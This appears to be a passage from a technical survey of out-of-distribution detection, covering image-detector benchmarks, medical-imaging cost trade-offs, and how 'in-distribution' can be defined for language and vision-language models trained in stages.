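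The next table gives AUROCs from 2023, averaged over 13 networks. OpenImage-O contains images of new classes from another source. In the last column, sketches of the training classes count as in-distribution and ImageNet-OOD photos count as OOD. Max-Logit scores an image by its largest logit, and Max-Cosine compares the direction of the image's features with that of each class.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
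|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

ASH beat the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight newer detectors in the study beat the MSP by more than 0.9 points. The researchers inspected the images on which the detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tends to flag images that look like textures, while ASH tends to flag images that look like text. These tendencies would help both detectors on a collection from another source, whatever its classes.

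The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the newer methods, because the researchers used settings that the methods' inventors had chosen on ImageNet, and these may not suit all 13 networks. KNN's 59.3% is suspiciously low. But ASH and ViM clearly worked on OpenImage-O with the same settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why their advantage disappeared.

Every detector is below 50% in the last column, so each one usually scored a sketch of a familiar object as more abnormal than a photo of an unfamiliar one. Under the class view, this is a serious failure. Under the error view, a sketch counts as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly. Sorting the sketches by this rule raises the MSP's AUROC on the same images from 46.4% to 76.8%, even though its scores for them stay the same.

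Whether Max-Logit's small gain over the MSP on ImageNet-OOD is an improvement also depends on which of the two views one takes. Max-Logit was slightly worse than the MSP at separating correctly classified photos from new classes (86.3% against 86.9%). It was better at separating misclassified photos from new classes (61.8% against 54.7%), because it rated the misclassified photos as more normal. That is an improvement if a misclassified cat is in-distribution because it is a cat, but it makes the detector worse for someone who wants to catch errors.

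A detector that is sensitive to style can reject many images that the classifier gets right. With a threshold that rejects three quarters of the ImageNet-OOD photos, the MSP also rejects 18% of ordinary photos, 42% of ImageNet-R images and 54% of corrupted photos, counting only images that the classifier gets right. ViM rejects 22%, 69% and 85% respectively.

### Full-spectrum tests

A full-spectrum benchmark defines OOD by class, so altered images of the training classes count as in-distribution and only new classes count as OOD. As Yang and colleagues recount the argument for this, generalising is the main goal of machine learning, so a model should cope with a change of conditions instead of flagging it. The tests for an earlier method, Generalized ODIN, counted covariate-shifted images as OOD. If dogs are a training class, a detector that accepts a blurred image of a dog would lose points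 in those tests but gain them in a full-spectrum one.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports both standard and full-spectrum results for ImageNet. Its detector, RAS, ranks the activations in a network's last internal layer by size, replaces each one with the average training value for that rank, and then computes the energy score. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five OOD datasets.

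| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.6% | 67.7% | 13.8 |
| Energy score | 84.0% | 66.7% | 17.4 |
| KNN | 82.6% | 66.3% | 16.2 |
| ViM | 84.4% | 69.1% | 15.4 |
| RAS | 86.6% | 70.3% | 16.3 |
| GradNorm | 83.3% | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| ASH | 89.7% | 76.3% | 13.4 |

ASH is best on both tests, but the order of the others changes. The energy score narrowly beats GradNorm on the standard test but trails it by 8.5 points on the full-spectrum test. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version, the full-spectrum averages are lower still, at 61.4% for the MSP and 59.0% for the energy score.

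Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, instead applied the same corruptions to both groups, reasoning that a change in the weather alters the appearance of unfamiliar vehicles as much as familiar ones. They used 15 kinds of corruption, at high severity, on ImageNet photos and five OOD datasets. The MSP's average AUROC fell from 86.9% on clean images to 72.8% on corrupted ones.

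Performance fell most for detectors that rely on stored information about the training data. The eleven that Lee and colleagues tested averaged about 50%, no better than guessing. ViM dropped from 87.6% to 30.3%. This did not happen with every training set. With CIFAR-100, MSP fell to 61.6%, while ViM and KNN did slightly better, at 62.9% and 65.4%.

The images still contained enough information to separate the groups. Lee and colleagues built a detector, DART, that keeps two running averages of the network's features, one for inputs it currently classifies as in-distribution and one for those it classifies as OOD. It scores each new image by its relative distance to the two averages, then updates them. DART reached 89% on the corrupted ImageNet images.

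In effect, DART estimates the out-distribution Q from the incoming images, so it needs a supply of OOD inputs that resemble one another. In the main tests, half of every batch was OOD and came from a single dataset. In a separate test that mixed all five OOD datasets, the AUROC was only 68%.

Both kinds of test treat a corrupted photo of a training class as in-distribution, even if the classifier mislabels it. A detector that rejects a mislabeled photo of this kind therefore gets a lower score, even though the rejection prevents an error.

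### When the image no longer contains the answer

Anthony and colleagues argue that models should not be expected to generalise to every covariate shift, and that a detector should flag inputs in which the shift hides, distorts or removes the visual cues needed for a reliable decision. For example, a pneumonia patient's X-ray might be so overexposed that the lungs are plain white. The label is still valid in a sense, but no radiologist could read it from the image. A classifier might still give a confident answer, but even a correct one would be a lucky guess and no reason to trust the classifier.

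This is a good objection to the rule that a known class is always in-distribution. It also exposes a weakness in the usual definition of covariate shift, which requires p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, to stay the same. A white image is compatible with every diagnosis, and if the training distribution P never produces one, P does not determine p(y|x) for that image.

The objection doesn't establish which new conditions should be flagged. Anthony and colleagues describe a continuum from harmless corruptions to ones that invalidate the task, and accept that the boundary is "not universally defined". For their own experiments, they just list which images count as OOD.

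The main experiment used networks trained to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign from about 25,000 photos without rulers, ink marks or colour charts. The OOD images were photos with ink or a colour chart. The experiment tested 40 detectors and averaged the results over 25 training runs.

Most detectors were better at detecting red ink than black, purple or green ink, even though red ink looks more like the lesions. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The researchers named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

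The 22 photos with red ink alone would be weak evidence by themselves, but the effect also appeared with hundreds of colour charts, and most detectors did worse when the researchers recoloured lesion-like charts black. The researchers also added small squares to chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, the detector did better on dark squares than on bright ones.

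Detectors that use a network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 points on marks of dissimilar colours, while those based on the classifier's confidence lost 1.5. According to the researchers, colour changes move an image's features in directions in which the training images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis detector gives less weight to those directions, so it underestimates the change. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap.

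The classifier's accuracy was 20 points lower on photos with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink. Ink beside a lesion usually leaves the lesion visible, though, so the classifier can still get the answer right. If its normal accuracy is above 70%, it is right about most photos with purple ink, and flagging them all would discard more correct answers than errors. Doctors may also be more likely to mark difficult lesions, in which case the ink did not cause the whole drop.

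Across the ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis detector found the marks. A high score from such a detector is therefore poor evidence of how much a shift has reduced accuracy.

### Measuring the errors and their costs

The second hospital can decide whether to flag scans from the new machine by measuring the model's accuracy on them and comparing the cost of a false alarm with that of a missed error. Suppose the model misreads 120 of 1,000 new scans, and a detector flags 300, including 90 of the errors. Suppose also that a radiologist's review costs one unit and always corrects the mistake. The table gives the total cost of three policies.

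| Cost of an uncorrected error | Accept every scan | Review only flagged scans | Review every scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 360 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

Each policy is the cheapest in one row, although the scans, model and detector are the same in every row. With these numbers, the detector is worth using when an error costs between about 3.3 and 23.3 times as much as a review. Below that range, the hospital should accept every scan, which is the policy under the class view. Above it, the hospital should review every scan, which is the policy under the density view.

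This calculation does not use P. The hospital could do the same calculation for scans from the original machine, and if errors were serious enough, it should send those for review too. It should also count missed cases of pneumonia separately from false diagnoses, because their consequences differ.

The error rate has to be estimated from scans with known diagnoses, and a small sample may not be enough. If the model misreads 24 of 200 labelled scans, the estimated error rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. If one error is as bad as ten reviews, reviewing every scan is better than accepting every scan only when the error rate is above 10%. The interval includes 10%, so 200 scans would not be enough to decide between the two.

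## Whether a model trained in stages on web data has one training distribution

Unlike the hospital in the last example, which could identify the X-rays that P was meant to describe, developers of large language models and vision-language models (which answer questions about images) have no single such collection. They usually start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text or match images to captions using an enormous body of web data. They then train it on written requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning, and on judgements about which of two answers is better, which is called preference training. A company may then fine-tune the model on its own data.

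Outsiders rarely know what these collections contain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose, and training data are among the subjects on which they disclose least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index added new indicators and companies that year, which may explain part of the fall.

### One request at four stages

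An input can be typical of the data used in one training stage but not of the data used in another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format. Suppose a developer pastes a bug ticket into a chat window. The ticket is laid out like a configuration file, with fields for the program, the fault and the desired behaviour, but no explicit request. The table shows how this ticket relates to each stage of an imaginary model's training.

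| Stage | Training data | Is the ticket ordinary? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages and public code | Yes, because code repositories hold many such files |
| Instruction tuning | Requests in full sentences, with answers | No |
| Preference training | Ranked answers to chat questions | No, although code that fixes the bug would be an ordinary answer |
| Company fine-tuning | The company's old tickets, with fixes | Yes |

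Without the last stage, the model might know how to fix the bug but describe the file instead. Wang and colleagues class this kind of error as a failure to follow instructions, not a lack of knowledge, so rewriting the ticket as a question might be enough. A plain question about yesterday's news has a form familiar from instruction tuning, but the facts are missing from pretraining, and rewording the question won't supply them. Calling both inputs "OOD" would hide whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to follow the instruction.

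*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) distinguishes the pretraining, fine-tuning and test distributions. It describes a common experiment in which researchers take a model pretrained on many languages, fine-tune it on labelled English examples and test it on other languages. One such model, Multilingual BERT, performed well across different scripts but systematically worse when the word order differed, as between English and Japanese. Japanese text was in-distribution relative to the model's pretraining data but out-of-distribution relative to its English fine-tuning data.

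### A separate threshold for each stage

Wang and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let p_k be the density of the data at stage k, and τ_k a threshold for that stage. An input x is OOD for stage k if

p_k(x) < τ_k,

and OOD for the model if it is OOD for at least one stage that is "operationally relevant to the task". They also allow other tests of being unlikely, such as falling outside an estimate of the stage's support.

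Under this definition, people have to specify which data they mean, so the bug ticket can be in-distribution for one dataset and OOD for another without contradiction. The definition could also improve benchmarks. Wang and colleagues want each test input to be labeled with the distribution it falls outside, since a method that helps with unfamiliar formats may not help with missing facts.

But someone still has to choose the thresholds and the relevant stages. The ticket is in-distribution if only pretraining counts, but OOD if instruction tuning counts too. Including more stages also produces more false alarms. If the checks for four stages each flag 5% of harmless requests independently, at least one check will flag about 19% of those requests (1 − 0.95⁴).

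The density p_k(x) has all the problems it had for images, and web data add another. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the pretraining distribution as a mixture of sources,

P_pre = Σ α_j P_j,

where α_j is the share of source j. The density of a page under the mixture is therefore at least α_j times its density under source j alone. If a source makes up one millionth of the data, its pages take at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, more bits to encode under the mixture than under that source alone. A page of text might take 3,000 bits, and ordinary pages differ by far more than 20. A threshold loose enough to accept ordinary variation would thus accept typical pages from almost any source in the mixture, including sources too rare for the model to have learned much from.

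Outsiders usually can't calculate p_k(x). Wang and colleagues call a stage's distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or a skewed sample is available, and unobservable if there is no sample. They note that pretraining distributions are often not fully observable, especially for proprietary models.

They propose surrounding the model with a system that can search, use tools, check its answers and ask for help. They argue that such a system needs only "actionable signals that an input is poorly handled". That is a sensible engineering goal, but it replaces the question about distributions with the error view. Some of their examples already take that view, such as treating the multiplication of twenty-digit numbers as OOD because models get it wrong. Any particular pair of such numbers is improbable under the training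 data, but almost any particular paragraph is too, so low probability alone doesn't make the multiplication OOD.

### OODBench and cases that other models find hard

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the class view for vision-language models, calling it "ill-posed" to build OOD tests for them from new categories. These models accept questions about anything, and nobody can list the categories in their pretraining data or show that one is absent. Lin and colleagues instead look for objects that training probably taught the model little about, even if the category is common. These objects are either marginal to the scene or unusual in form.

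They start with labelled photos from four existing datasets, two of which show streets from a car. CLIP and BLIP-2, both trained on images with text, then score how well each photo x matches the name c of an object in it. A model flags the pair if

S(x, c) < 0.05, or S(x, c) < S(x, c′) for some other name c′.

Pairs that only one model flags go into an easier OOD set, and pairs that both flag go into a harder one. People check a sample of these pairs. The ranking rule is strict, at least as the formula is written. In a photo of a person on a horse, "person" and "horse" can't both rank first, so at least one counts as OOD even if the picture is clear.

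The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, which ask whether the object is in the photo. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

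All ten models in the study scored 21 to 34 points lower on the hardest pairs than on ordinary ones. Most of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current systems would do. Unfamiliar objects don't fully explain the drop. When the researchers asked Gemini to work step by step, its accuracy on the hardest pairs rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, so it must have been able to recognise some of the objects it had missed.

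Lin and colleagues offer separate evidence that the pairs are OOD. They searched the training data of 50 open models for matching image-text pairs and found negligible overlap for 49. From this they infer that the pairs would be OOD for at least 89% of comparable models. The calculation treats the 50 models as independent, although developers often train on the same public collections. Low overlap would also be stronger evidence if ordinary pairs overlapped much more often.

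For closed models, the evidence of a shift in distribution is the drop in accuracy, but this evidence isn't independent because accuracy also guided the benchmark's design. The researchers tried one to four scoring models and settled on two, partly because the models under test did worst on the resulting pairs. They took this as a sign that these pairs were closest to what is OOD for those models. They chose the threshold of 0.05 because it best separated the easier set from the harder one in a single model's scores.

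I think the method turns OOD into "hard for the model", although it measures difficulty with CLIP and BLIP-2 rather than the model under test. The difficulty seems to be widely shared, since replacing both scorers with other models changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points in tests on four models. But an image can be hard without being improbable. Many developers train on COCO, one of the four datasets, and a half-hidden chair is typical of its photos.

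### In-distribution as the classes a user names

A more common response is to ignore the pretraining data and let the user say what counts as in-distribution. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) did this with "no training except using the given known class names". *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) explicitly defines out-of-distribution by the classes in the task, "not the data distribution during pre-training".

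The detector puts each class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a cat" and measures the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of each phrase. The score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), computed with these similarities in place of logits and, in most of the experiments, a temperature of 1.

Suppose the names are "cat", "dog" and "ship". A cat photo with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 to these names scores 36.2%, and a lynx photo with 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16 scores 34.7%, so a threshold of 35% flags the lynx. If the user adds "lynx" to the list, and the lynx photo has a similarity of 0.32 to that name, the lynx becomes in-distribution even though the photo, the model and the training data have not changed.

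The threshold has to change, though. With four names, the lowest possible score falls from 33.3% to 25%, and the lynx photo scores 27.3%. Ming and colleagues set the threshold so that a high share of in-distribution images, such as 95%, pass. Researchers call the method "zero-shot", which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines as using no in-distribution images in training or inference. But setting the threshold this way still requires a sample of in-distribution images, so someone has to decide whether to include sketches or blurred photos.

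In 2022, the method's average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 99.8% when the task used ten ImageNet classes, 94.5% with 100, and 91.5% with all 1,000. Adding classes makes the task harder, and it also makes the OOD datasets more likely to contain images that belong to one of those classes.

In one of the paper's harder tests, dogs are in-distribution and wolves are OOD. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which almost certainly included wolves, and this probably helps it tell them from dogs. "OOD" in this test therefore covers things the model recognizes well. This usage has continued in *NegRefine* (2025), which also defines an in-distribution image as one that belongs to a class the user has named.

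### Language models with a permitted scope

A bank that deploys a language model as an assistant may want it to decline requests for poems, even though the model can write them and poems are common in its training data. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, write that training on web-scale data has blurred the old boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD). They instead ask whether a request x falls within an agent's scope S, and treat this as OOD detection.

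Under this definition, "out-of-distribution" means "outside what the provider permits". A bank's assistant would reject a request for a poem, while a poetry app built on the same model would accept it and reject a question about mortgages. Neither company has to know anything about the pretraining data, but the label no longer indicates whether the model would answer well. The bank's assistant might write a good poem and get an obscure tax question wrong.

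Shaheen and Mendelson's detector learns only from in-scope requests. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each request, it keeps the ten strongest features in every layer. It then counts how often feature i in one layer occurs with feature j in the next, and converts the counts into probabilities p(j|i). The detector classifies a request as out of scope if its transitions have low probability. In a preliminary test on 12 pairs, checking only which features appeared gave an average AUROC of 84.5%, and checking pairs from neighbouring layers gave 91.6%.

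When a scope was fairly coherent, such as one type of news, the full detector was competitive with a strong method that requires fine-tuning. With the smaller of two Gemma models, it did much worse on CLINC150, whose requests cover 150 specific purposes, from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features too coarse to separate so many purposes. A permitted scope can be any list a company chooses, and the requests on it may have nothing in common inside the network.

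### An unlabelled sample as the reference

The user can also supply examples instead of names or rules. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, pass unlabelled examples through a pretrained model without changing it. They compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features z, and score new inputs by

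(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This is the Mahalanobis detector with one centre for all the data instead of one per class. The table lists its AUROCs for three sizes of DINOv3, an image model.

| Model size | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Base | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Large | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

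Barkley and colleagues compared this with a more elaborate detector that judges how typical an input is of its neighbourhood in feature space. On the ImageNet tests, the average gap between the two shrank from 9.3 points with the small model to 0.5 with the large one. Text results were similar but less uniform. On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 79.1% with BERT, an older language model, to 90.3% with Qwen3-4B, so it is possible to recognise a varied scope. With film reviews as the in-distribution data, however, BERT did slightly better (96.5% against 95.1%).

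They describe the problem as detecting inputs outside a model's training data, but their experiments measure how well a detector can tell the user's sample from other inputs. The objects in CIFAR-100 did not become less similar to DINOv3's pretraining data as the model grew. The larger model represents images in a way that makes the user's sample easier to tell from other pictures. This may be all a company needs to screen requests, and the elaborate detector adds only about 5.4 milliseconds per request with Qwen3-4B.

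A sample is as ambiguous here as it was for CIFAR-10. If a user supplies 1,000 photos of pets, all taken indoors, the detector may flag a photo of a dog on a beach, which it would have accepted if given a list of class names instead.

### Whether secret data leave anything to test

Lin and colleagues argue that nobody can verify that a category is new to a model when the training data are closed. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* makes the same point about the "wug test", in which psychologists see whether people can inflect a made-up word. The test works on a language model only if the word is new to it, and researchers can't be sure it is without the training data.

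Audits of a model's behaviour recover some of the missing information. *BenchChecker* (2026) found signs that every closed model it examined had trained on code from the repositories behind two bug-fixing benchmarks. It also warns that developers may exclude even popular repositories, for example because of licences. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), one test flagged two of three model families, all but Gemma 3, for training on a set of mathematics problems, but the paper calls such signals "suggestive rather than definitive". According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), individual training examples can leave weak statistical traces in modern language models. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) accepts that evidence from a model's outputs alone "cannot prove that specific data was used in training".

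Even a perfect audit of this kind would show only whether a text was in the training set, not whether it is typical of that set. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) recommends testing closed models on data from after their reported training cutoff. If the reported date is right, such data are new to the model, but they may still resemble its training data, just as tomorrow's weather forecast will read much like yesterday's.

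People who keep the old concept reply that a test needs a stated reference, not a full history of the model. Zhao calls the pretraining mixture "opaque and uncontrolled" but still defines detection as a test of whether x comes from a distribution P_ID or another. Even if the developer kept the training data secret, a bank could name last year's customer requests as P_ID, keep a sample, measure how far this year's requests differ from it, and check the result.

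Both sides are right about different claims. It is possible to test whether a request is unlike the bank's past requests, but if the training data are closed, outsiders can't test whether it is unlike anything the model was trained on. Secrecy is only part of the difficulty. Publishing the data would let everyone search them, but it wouldn't settle which distribution they represent, just as the public files of CIFAR-10 don't settle it for that dataset.

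Researchers can study novelty relative to training itself by building a model for the purpose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no spelling mistakes. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how the text is split into units. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words, which gives them a shift of known kind and size. They also apply their method to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get a model to break its rules, and describe these as OOD too. But nobody outside the developer of a large commercial model can check how many such prompts were in its training data.
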